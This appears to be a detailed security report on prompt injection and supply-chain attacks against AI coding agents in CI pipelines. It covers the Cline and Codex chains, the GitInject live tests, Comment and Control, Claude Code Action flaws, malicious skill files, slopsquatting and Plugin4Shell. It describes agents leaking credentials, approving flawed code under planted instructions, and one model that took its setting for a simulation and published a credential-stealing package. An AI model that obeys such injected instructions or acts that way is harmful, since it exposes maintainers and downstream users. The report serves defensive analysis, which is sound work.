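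The proposed route then went through the cache again. An attacker would use the credentials to plant altered files there for a more privileged build workflow, which would run one of them during its tests. The last stage involved a fake release of Codex. A maintainer deleting the fake would start a workflow that the attacker had prepared, which could obtain the right to publish to npm. OpenAI used trusted publishing, so there was no permanent npm token to steal. The attacker would instead have obtained a short-lived credential by running code in an approved workflow.

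Worty and Madder write that the vulnerability let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the real package. Antipov reports more limited evidence. Depi ran commands and extracted the credentials in its own test environment, but did not show that it could publish an altered version of Codex.

OpenAI's public configuration also ran the agent in a read-only sandbox, but Depi tested the escape in a mode that lets the agent write to its working folder. Antipov therefore considers the full chain unproven against OpenAI's original settings. *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the mode Depi tested as the default for OpenAI's ready-made component, so the result may matter more to other projects.

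GitHub restricted the cache in June 2026, so the cache step as described would probably have worked only before then, or through a workflow that could still write to the cache. In September, GitHub added a setting that lets maintainers limit cache access for each workflow or job (Gooding, 2026, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*).

Depi reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme. OpenAI fixed the configuration and replaced the agent with a plain call to a model that cannot run commands, although a stranger's issue can still influence the label the model suggests. OpenAI paid an initial reward of $1,000 and allowed Depi to publish; the final assessment was still under way in mid-November. Antipov found no confirmation that anyone had tampered with the npm package, and Codex users did not need to install a fix.

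The evidence for the two chains differs most in the later steps:

| Step | Cline | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|
| An issue makes the agent run an outsider's commands | Khan showed this in a copy of the repository, and an unknown user posted a similar issue in the real one | Depi showed this in its own test environment |
| The commands reach beyond the agent's limits | No escape needed, because the shell ran on the runner | Depi showed this in a less restrictive sandbox mode than OpenAI's |
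| A more privileged job loads poisoned files | Failed nightly jobs suggest this | Possible, depending on the job's cache permissions |
| The attacker gains the right to publish | Someone used a compromised token, probably stolen by this route | Possible, but not shown |
| Users receive an altered package | Yes, for about eight hours | No evidence of this |

In both projects, the job that strangers could reach was minor. If the agent had sorted an issue badly or chosen the wrong label, a maintainer would have lost a few minutes. A team that judges an agent by the importance of its task could easily approve either agent with little scrutiny. The danger was that the release job in the same repository loaded files from a place where the minor job could leave them, so anyone who controlled the minor job might also control the release.

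### What the agent added

Khan concludes that none of the attack's components was new and that the danger came from combining them. Cline and Snyk make much the same point. Researchers had documented prompt injection, cache poisoning and credential theft well before December 2025, and the security company Aikido had publicly warned about agents configured like Cline's.

However, the removal rule that let the attack work in a single run was only a month old when Cline added the agent, and GitHub closed the route for most such workflows the following June. GitHub's changes to its own service therefore raised and then lowered the risk from the same workflow file within about seven months.

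The second half of the combination also works without an agent. In May 2026 an attacker opened a pull request to TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that a workflow ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges before any maintainer had approved it. The code planted altered packages in the cache, and the release workflow loaded them. The attacker then took that workflow's short-lived credential and used it to publish malicious versions to npm. These versions carried valid provenance because the project's own release workflow had produced the signed record. A check for missing provenance, which helped expose the unauthorized Cline release, would not have caught them.

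An attacker can also turn the text of an issue into commands without an agent. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays findings by the security company Radware about a campaign against 61 public repositories. Someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments containing hidden commands, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. The commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code. Radware found evidence that they ran in two cases but could not say whether any code changed as a result.

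Khan describes agents as an easy way into pipelines that attackers could previously reach only by contributing code, compromising a maintainer or exploiting an older kind of workflow flaw. But the TanStack attacker also needed only a GitHub account and a pull request. An agent may not make the attacker's job much easier than a badly configured workflow already does.

Adding an agent mainly makes more workflows exploitable. TanStack's workflow ran a stranger's code, and the workflows vulnerable to the September campaign pasted a stranger's text into a command. Reviewers have long known to look for both mistakes. Cline's triage workflow avoided both, but it placed the issue title in a prompt, and the agent turned the title into a command. Cline now considers giving an agent in this position a shell "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

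That comparison assumes the agent will do what the stranger asks. A command pasted into a shell script runs every time, whereas an agent may refuse or ignore an instruction. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* recommends assuming prompt injection will succeed whenever an attacker controls the input. Khan's tests are consistent with this advice, but they covered one model and one project's workflow, so they do not show how often other agents would obey.

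## Testing prompt injection on live pipelines

Khan's tests did not show how agents other than Cline's would respond to a stranger's instructions. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, an open-source framework for testing prompt injection on working pipelines. They ran eleven attacks against five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They used nine models and ran each test five times. Agents from all four providers were vulnerable to at least one attack the researchers rated high severity.

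### How a test runs

GitInject creates a public repository on GitHub and loads it with a workflow, source code and any secrets the workflow needs. It then opens a pull request or an issue that contains the attack, waits for GitHub to run the workflow, and collects the logs. After checking the outcome, it deletes the repository so that nothing carries over to the next run.

The attacker in these tests is an outsider who acts only through pull requests, issues and comments, and cannot change the main branch or read the secrets. The researchers played both attacker and victim, using their own accounts and keys.

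For most attacks, GitInject checks GitHub for the resulting change, for instance a comment that now contains a token. This check works even when the attack fools the agent. But an agent that reviews a malicious change and fails to mention the flaw leaves no such trace, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged those reviews against written criteria, and the researchers read every verdict they reported.

### Results by attack and provider

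The table shows how many combinations of attack and workflow succeeded, out of those the researchers tried.

| Attacker's aim | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a flaw | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | not applicable | 5 of 6 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 0 of 1 | not applicable | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
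| Run up the owner's bill for the model | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Total | 3 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 3 | 15 of 23 |

The table is a poor ranking of providers. A combination counts as a success if it worked with any of the models tried, and two of Codex's five successes occurred only with GPT-4o mini, the weakest of its three models. The workflows also gave their agents different tools and credentials.

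The billing attack worked everywhere, probably because the agent only has to keep working. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and requests a very long answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, one pull request cost the repository's owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused. A hundred would cost $32 to $111, unless GitHub or the model's provider slowed them down.

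Cline's agent responded to anyone who mentioned it in a comment. When an issue contained a request for what looked like a routine diagnostic check, the agent published a list of the owner's private repositories.

### Instruction files in unmerged pull requests

The most damaging attacks used instruction files. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md, Codex loads AGENTS.md, and Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md. To review a pull request, the tested workflows copied the proposed version of the repository onto the runner, including any instruction file the contributor had added. The agent's software loaded that file as guidance from the operator before the review began, so a stranger could give instructions to the agent reviewing their pull request.

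In one test, the researchers submitted a pull request with a module meant to protect a website against forged requests. The module compared secret tokens in a way that leaked information through its response time, which could help an attacker guess them. Claude reported this flaw when the pull request contained no instruction file. After the researchers added a CLAUDE.md file with instructions to leave such comparisons to a separate security team, Claude wrote that the code handled the comparison appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. The attack didn't need a command line or stolen credentials, so removing the agent's access to the command line and to credentials would not have stopped it.

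Another test compared two ways of delivering the same instruction. Gemini CLI withholds its model key from the commands the agent runs, but its process on the runner still holds the key. The researchers instructed the agent to fetch the key from that process. With each of three Gemini models, the instruction failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request's description and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md.

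The difference held for most of the models. The next table shows the number of successful attacks, excluding the billing attack and the tests of Cline.

| Model | Text of a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
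| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in a description or issue, which fits the researchers' view that the most capable models increasingly resist this route. But seven of the nine obeyed both instruction files. Small changes in wording made no difference in a further test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, and all twenty worked in an instruction file but failed in a description.

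Isbarov and colleagues argue that this weakness will outlast individual patches because a project has to give the agent its conventions somehow, and a file the agent could ignore would be useless for that. They also say that once the software has loaded a file as trusted, the model cannot tell whether it came from the owner or a stranger. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still resisted, so they must have relied on some other cue, perhaps the suspicious content of the instructions. Two attacks per model are too few to show whether newer models generally resist, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the tests, followed the malicious instructions in both.

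The researchers repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, using workflows they had to write themselves. Placing the malicious text in the instruction file worked in all five runs of both attacks on both platforms. Placing it in the description failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it stole a token in all five runs and misled the reviewer in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate a contributor's text from the operator's, but they did not check.

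### What simulators miss

Creating a real repository for every test is slow, so most earlier studies gave agents simulated tools. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three such simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They combined ten attack tasks with five models and two jobs, reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build. Of the 100 combinations, 69 worked in all three simulators and had a corresponding live result. Of these 69 "attack channels", as the researchers call them, 14 succeeded in live runs and 55 failed.

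| Simulator | Successful attacks it missed | Failed attacks it called successful | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 51 of 69 (73.9%) |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 55 of 69 (79.7%) |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 55 of 69 (79.7%) |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the highest agreement scores even though they found no working attacks. Agreement is the share of attacks classified correctly, and 55 of the 69 attacks fail, so a program that labeled every attack a failure without running anything would also score 79.7%. AgentDojo scores lower because its eight false alarms outnumber the four working attacks it caught.

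A fairer score averages a simulator's accuracy on successful attacks with its accuracy on failed attacks. AgentDojo scores (28.6% + 85.5%) / 2, or about 57%. InjecAgent and ToolEmu each score (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, no better than random guessing.

Most of the misses come from things that exist only on a real runner. For example, the standard step that copies a repository onto the runner also saves the repository token in a settings file, unless the maintainers switch this off. In a simulator, the agent may obey the attacker and look for the token, but the simulated command line has no such file and returns nothing, so the simulator records a failed attack. The false alarms occur when the simulator lets an agent read a credential or contact an outside server that a real sandbox would have blocked.

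GitHub's own rules can also stop an outsider from carrying out an attack that works for a repository's owner. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed one against an agent that repairs failed builds. A pull request would add a test whose error message contained instructions for the agent. When the researchers tried this from the repository owner's account, it worked in all five runs, and the agent moved the label of a released version to code that nobody had reviewed. When they tried it from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it required information about the pull request that GitHub leaves out when the change comes from someone else's copy of the repository. The researchers dropped the attack, since only people who could already change the repository could use it.

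The miss rates apply only to this set of tasks. Six of the ten tasks depended on features of a real runner that the simulators lacked, so the simulators had almost no chance of detecting the attacks in those tasks. The 95% confidence interval for AgentDojo's miss rate is also wide, from 45% to 88%, because only 14 channels succeeded. The researchers do not blame the simulators, which other teams designed for other settings, and expect adding the missing features would narrow the gap.

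### How far the live results reach

Every GitInject workflow started without a maintainer's approval. If a project requires approval, the agent runs under the same conditions as in the tests once someone approves the workflow.

The researchers also switched the Gemini workflow to a trigger that gives it access to the project's secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning. GitHub normally withholds those secrets from workflows that run on a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project. The theft of Gemini's model key depends on the switch. GitHub's restriction should also limit the attacks on the Claude and Codex reviewers, because these agents need a key to run. Those attacks therefore matter most to projects that have found a way to give the agent its key when it reviews outsiders' work.

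The researchers chose which attacks and workflows to test, so their 65% success rate (15 of 23 combinations) isn't an estimate of how many agent pipelines are vulnerable. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, and a real attacker could open more issues to keep trying. Vendors have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

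### Comment and Control

In GitInject, the Claude workflows resisted every attempt to steal a token through a description or an issue, but another Anthropic product was among the three agents that the security researcher Aonan Guan successfully attacked in *Comment and Control* (April 2026). Guan developed the attacks partly with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The title plays on "command and control", the servers from which attackers direct machines they have taken over. These attacks needed no such server because the agent posted the stolen credentials on GitHub.

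Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review pasted the title of each pull request into its prompt and did not restrict the agent's tools. A hostile title made the agent collect credentials from the runner and post them in a comment as a "security finding". Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command Guan had used and expanded its security documentation, but said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan notes that another ordinary command retrieves the same information.

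The attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action began with an issue. Further comments increased the pressure until the agent publicly posted its own model key. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.

GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the agent's commands, scanned its changes for secrets, and used a firewall to limit outside connections. Guan hid instructions in a part of an issue that the agent reads but GitHub's web page does not display. A maintainer would see a harmless request and assign it to Copilot. Other programs on the runner still held the credentials, and the agent could read them. The agent encoded them in a form the scanner did not recognise and put them in a pull request, which the firewall had to allow.

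GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue. After Guan supplied evidence from Copilot's code, GitHub reopened it, paid $500 and said it was exploring further restrictions. In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan complained that none of the three vendors had published an advisory. Some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn that they needed to update.

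Guan's attacks and GitInject used different products and wording, so their results do not contradict each other. The results suggest that a team should not infer much about its own workflow from a model's refusals in someone else's.

### The Claude Code Action flaw

By default, only people with write access to a repository can start Claude Code Action, the component at the centre of the Cline attack. In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found a way around this rule. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the action's access check let every GitHub App through, on the assumption that the repository's administrators had installed it. But anyone can register an App and use it to open issues in public repositories where nobody has installed it. The action also checked that a human had started the run when it responded to a mention of Claude, but skipped this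 check when it ran on a prompt written into the workflow.

RyotaK used an App to start the action with an issue. The issue's description was made to look like an error message, much as Khan had done with a title. Claude took the description as a sign that it had failed to read the issue, and tried to recover by following the instructions inside. It then copied the settings of its own process, including credentials, into the public issue. An attacker could use two of those credentials to get a token from Anthropic's server that allowed changes to the repository's code and workflows.

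Anthropic's own repository for the action used a similar workflow. An attacker could have altered the action there, and other projects would have loaded the altered version into their pipelines. RyotaK exploited the flaw to make a test commit but did not attack those projects.

RyotaK also found a problem in the example workflow that Anthropic offered for sorting issues. It let anyone start the agent, as Cline's workflow did. Anthropic's documentation called this setting risky but suggested it for jobs that could change only issues. Even that permission could be enough to take over the repository, in four steps:

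1. A stranger's issue makes the sorting agent reveal its token in the public summary of the run.
2. The stranger waits until a trusted user opens an issue that asks Claude for help.
3. The stranger uses the token to edit that issue before Claude reads it.
4. A second workflow, which has far more powerful credentials, treats the edited text as the trusted user's request.

Anthropic closed the gap for GitHub Apps within four days by blocking them by default. Over the following months it turned off the public summary, removed credentials from the environment of programs the agent starts, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the triggering event. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting strangers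 start the agent.

### What later versions block

According to *Security*, Anthropic's documentation for the action, the defaults as of June 2026 prevent apps and users without write access from starting the agent unless the maintainers allow it. The action also strips hidden text, like the kind Guan used against Copilot, before the model reads an issue. If maintainers let strangers start the agent, the action tries to keep credentials away from the commands it runs, which *Security* says "reduces but does not eliminate prompt injection risk".

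Anthropic has also limited the files that a pull request can use to control Claude. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a flaw that let a settings file in a pull request run a program of the attacker's choice on the runner, without having to persuade the model. Since version 1.0.74, Claude Code Action has replaced such settings with the copies from the pull request's target branch. By late April, the replaced files included the repository's top-level CLAUDE.md. GitInject's attack through that file therefore probably no longer works against an up-to-date version of the action, and Isbarov and colleagues warn that fixes may have made any of their results out of date.

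But the protection had gaps. In April the developer mahangu (2026) pointed out in *fix: restoreConfigFromBase covers nested CLAUDE.md* that the list left out CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, and proposed adding them. Anthropic also offers a simpler component for running Claude in a pipeline, but *Security* warns that the component neither checks who started the run nor restores these files.

Microsoft (2026) found another way to reach credentials, reporting that Anthropic's protection covered commands but not Claude's file-reading tool. That tool ran inside Claude's own process, where the model key was still available. The researchers presented the theft as a compliance review and asked for the key in slightly altered form, which got past both Claude's safeguards and GitHub's scan for secrets. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files in May, six days after the report.

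Microsoft began this work after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. In a copy of a large documentation project, someone disguised an attack as a feature request. The agent opened a pull request with hidden code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if the project had merged and published it. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which instructions worked.

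At the Black Hat security conference in August, Novee Security researchers presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex that started from malicious GitHub issues. According to ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026), the Gemini flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* lists the corrected versions of Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

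| Product | What an attacker could do | First version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Start a program through a settings file in a pull request | 1.0.74 |
| Claude Code Action | Start the agent through a GitHub App | 1.0.94 or earlier |
| Claude Code | Read the model key with the file-reading tool | 2.1.128 |
| Claude Code | Send data out through a web address that Claude could visit without asking | 2.1.163 |
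| Gemini CLI | Run commands before the sandbox started | 0.39.1 (0.1.22 for its GitHub action) |
| Codex | Exploit an unsafe workflow through an issue | None; maintainers must change the workflow |

Updating therefore helps users of Claude Code and Gemini CLI, while Codex users have to inspect their own workflow files. An update may still leave a way around an earlier fix. Anthropic had made its action ignore text edited after the triggering event. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how a collaborator who could manage issues but not change code got around this cut-off. The collaborator waited for a maintainer to authorise a run, then moved the cut-off forward so that the agent would accept text added later.

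## Checking the packages, plugins and services that agents depend on

In the attacks described so far, a stranger sent text to an agent through an issue, a comment or a pull request. Agents also bring outside material into the pipeline when they install a package, load a plugin or call a service that holds their keys. Whoever controls one of these may gain control of the agent or its machine. All three are part of the project's software supply chain, which consists of the packages, tools, services and build steps that its software depends on.

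A person may see little of what an agent installs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides coding agents into levels by what a human must approve. At one level, the agent installs packages while a developer supervises the session and approves risky steps. At the next, the developer approves only the finished result, such as a pull request. By then, any code that a package runs during installation has already run.

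### Packages that the agent chooses

Bloom Security, which sells protection against bad installs, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical workplace computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). These figures are rough. Bloom also estimates two to three direct installs a day on developer machines (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). That makes 60 to 90 a month, far fewer than 350, unless the daily figure applies to each of the five or more agents on such a machine.

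Agents sometimes ask for packages that do not exist, because language models can invent plausible names. Anyone can register one of these names on a public registry and publish malicious code under it, a technique known as slopsquatting. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. Nearly one in five of the recommended packages did not exist, and the models invented more than 200,000 different names, according to Xygeni's *npm Package Security*.

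Many of the names were also predictable. When researchers repeated the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution*. An attacker can therefore prompt a popular model repeatedly, note which names recur and register them first.

Those models are now several generations old, so the one-in-five rate is a poor guide to current agents. The security vendor TrendAI reports that tools with live checks on package names, such as Claude Code and Codex, reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. This is plausible, since an agent can notice when an install fails and look for the right package. But if an attacker has already registered the wrong name, the install succeeds and the agent gets no warning.

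Invented package names do reach real agents. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the unused npm package name react-codeshift. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Xygeni reports that agent instructions written by AI had already spread the name to 237 repositories, and Eriksen found agents trying to run the package. No attacker had planted the name, but one could have registered it before he did.

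*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 read setup instructions that mentioned a Python package that did not exist. The model treated its surroundings as a simulation, but it had a real internet connection. It wrote the package, added code to steal credentials and published it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. In about an hour, 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, downloaded and ran it.

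An attacker can also make an assistant recommend a malicious package that already exists. Trent describes an intrusion that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. The attacker took over a developer's active session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned PyPI package. The package stole GitHub tokens and source code. The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program that spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The first step depended on the assistant, but the program later spread through stolen credentials, as in attacks without agents.

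### Skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Developers download skills from public marketplaces or copy them from other repositories. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that skills rarely pass through the scans and reviews that companies apply to packages.

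Estimates of how many public skills are dangerous vary with the definition. Yang and colleagues cite one study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%, and another that found critical flaws in 13.4% of the skills it covered. The second figure includes mistakes such as exposed secrets.

Yang and colleagues tested what agents do once a malicious skill is in the repository. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack techniques for testing defences. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which gave 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a "preflight" step that the agent had to complete before starting work. The researchers mixed these files with legitimate skills.

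The researchers then asked two agents to review the available skills and then build a simple web app. The agents were Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen Code, running Qwen3 Coder Plus. Transurban, an Australian toll-road company that took part in the study, used both agents. They ran in a sandbox for up to 120 seconds, with every action approved automatically.

An attack counted as successful if the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had. By this measure Gemini CLI fell for 96.1% of the attacks and Qwen Code for 74.0%. It made little difference which model had written the description. The aim of the command mattered more, at least for Qwen Code:

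| Aim of the hidden command | Both agents | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into a system | 91.2% | 95.2% | 87.2% |
| Avoid detection | 90.4% | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| Gain higher permissions | 86.6% | 95.5% | 77.7% |
| Explore the system | 86.5% | 97.1% | 75.9% |
| Steal account names and passwords | 83.6% | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Run malicious code | 83.2% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Gather data | 79.1% | 97.9% | 60.4% |
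| Keep a foothold | 77.1% | 93.8% | 60.4% |
| Communicate with compromised systems | 73.2% | 97.4% | 49.1% |
| Disrupt or destroy data | 72.3% | 87.9% | 56.2% |
| Send data out | 67.2% | 95.5% | 38.5% |

Qwen Code resisted most when a command sent data out, perhaps because that looks out of place in a request to build a web app. Its figures are less certain than Gemini CLI's because it often mentioned the preflight step without clearly committing to it. Three small language models judged the transcripts by majority vote, but one alone would have put Qwen Code's rate at 22.4% and another at 94.8%. A researcher who read a sample without seeing the votes arrived at 70.9%, which supports the majority verdict.

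The most quoted result is that the agents explicitly recognised the threat in only 1.99% of runs. Adding the two agents' results together shows where that figure fits:

| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said it would run the command, or confirmed that it had | 4,786 | 85.0% |
| Never mentioned the preflight step | 421 | 7.5% |
| Mentioned it without committing or refusing | 236 | 4.2% |
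| Declined it as irrelevant to the task | 74 | 1.3% |
| Identified it as unsafe and declined | 112 | 2.0% |
| Total | 5,629 | 100% |

So the agents avoided the attack in 15% of runs, mostly without any sign that they had noticed it, and a team should not rely on that happening. But the 1.99% figure does not mean that the agents caused harm in the other 98% of runs. A separate check for executed commands confirmed only one in all 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the sandbox, which often stopped an agent after it had announced its intention. They may be right, but the experiment cannot show how many agents would have run the command and how many would have stopped after reading it more closely.

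The researchers consider their success rates a lower bound on the risk, because they used a single simple disguise and a real attacker could try better ones. That is reasonable for the disguise, but they also counted a stated intention as a success, which raises the rates. The results cover only two agents and one task, and the request itself directed the agents to the skills.

### A pinned plugin that nobody verified

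Yang and colleagues recommend that companies review outside skills before an agent loads them. A review helps only if the agent later runs the reviewed version. Plugin marketplaces try to ensure this by pinning, which means recording the exact commit that passed review. Git, the system that stores the code, identifies each commit by a hash, a long string calculated from its contents and history, so changing a file also changes the hash.

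AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a pinned commit from Git without checking that the files they received belonged to it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch whose name looked like the pinned hash. Git would deliver that branch's contents, and the agent's software would report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this flaw.

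The attack relied on an error by ordinary installation software and did not need to deceive a language model. The agent made the consequences worse because a plugin inherits the agent's permissions and often the developer's. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless installed plugin without any action by the user.

AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, writes that millions of agents were vulnerable. An attacker could have reached far fewer, because the victim also had to have installed a plugin from a repository the attacker controlled. The branch trick did not work on GitHub, which rejects the branch names it requires. But gaining control of a repository is not especially hard. AIR reports that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use affected 134,000 agents.

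AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June. Trent lists fixes in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not fixed the Copilot client when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. A marketplace cannot solve the problem for its users, because the missing check belongs in the agent's software.

### The identity check behind a release

A hash can show that a file has not changed, but a registry must also control who may publish the next version. Under trusted publishing, npm does this by checking where the release workflow comes from. Maintainers register the repository and the workflow's filename in advance, and GitHub confirms the origin of each run in a signed identity token.

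Bloom found that npm recorded the repository by name and did not check the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository and includes in the token. Zorz explains that if a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old name could become available for an attacker to register. The attacker could then add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish new versions of the package without stealing anything. These versions would carry valid provenance, and comparing the repository's name with the one in npm's settings would show a match.

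Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package of its own and counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if the repository had never published a version of the package through this system, because the first release tied the package to the permanent number. Zorz does not mention this limit for the period before the fix, and notes that GitHub has not said whether it tied older configurations to the number retroactively. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

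Bloom reported it on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it. According to The Hacker News, npm also stopped accepting trusted publishing from workflows triggered by issue comments. Agents often run in such workflows, so this change removes one way for a stranger's comment to lead to a release.

The flaw had nothing to do with AI. Bloom argues that agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages, and says it blocked a customer's agent from installing an exposed package. The attempted install shows that agents use these packages, but an exposed package is not necessarily malicious.

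Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes a June 2026 attack that exploited a similar weakness. The attacker used a maintainer's compromised account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a self-spreading program that stole credentials. The counterfeit release workflow ran from temporary branches, so the attacker never touched the protected main branch. npm accepted the releases with valid provenance. This was ordinary account theft, but an agent that checked only for valid provenance would have installed the packages.

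### The keys that a service holds for its agents

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's software to AI models from different providers. Gateways attract attackers because they usually hold the keys for all those providers. On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM that stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

The events that led to that release began with an agent service. According to the developers' account in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), someone on the team accidentally published the master key to their Agent Platform, a tool for running agents, in a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed quickly, removed the file from view and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

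On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that let agents open pull requests. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens by adding workflows to temporary branches, and deleted the records of the workflow runs.

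One more safeguard could have stopped the release. Normally, an engineer had to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, had to approve it. That week, to allow more frequent releases, the team had let any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other. PyPI quarantined the package about an hour and 45 minutes after it was published.

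This was familiar credential theft, and the attacker did not need to deceive an agent. The first mistake resembles Cline's, since both teams knew a credential was exposed and left it working. The agents mattered because the team had given them a token that could be used to take over the organisation, when they needed only permission to open pull requests. Boost Security describes an earlier, separate attack on LiteLLM, in which the group TeamPCP published two malicious versions and exposed 70 private repositories.

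### An order for checking a new dependency

A team can check a new package, plugin, skill or service in five steps. The order matters because even a perfect record of a package's contents is useless if the package came from the wrong publisher.

1. Confirm the source. Start from the real project's own website or repository and follow its link to the registry. A search of the registry alone is not enough, because an invented name looks genuine once someone has registered it. If a maintainer has renamed or moved the repository, find out who controls the old name.

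2. Fix the exact content. Record the hash of the version that someone reviewed, and have the installer compare it with the files that arrive. For a skill, the review has to cover the written instructions as well as the scripts, since a sentence can tell the agent to run a command.

3. Find out what runs during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running the install scripts of dependencies unless the project allows them. The project keeps its list of permitted packages in an ordinary file, so an agent that can edit this file could approve a script itself. Blocking scripts is also not sufficient for packages that npm fetches directly from a Git repository. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warns that these can run code during installation even with scripts turned off,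 and recommends blocking them by default.

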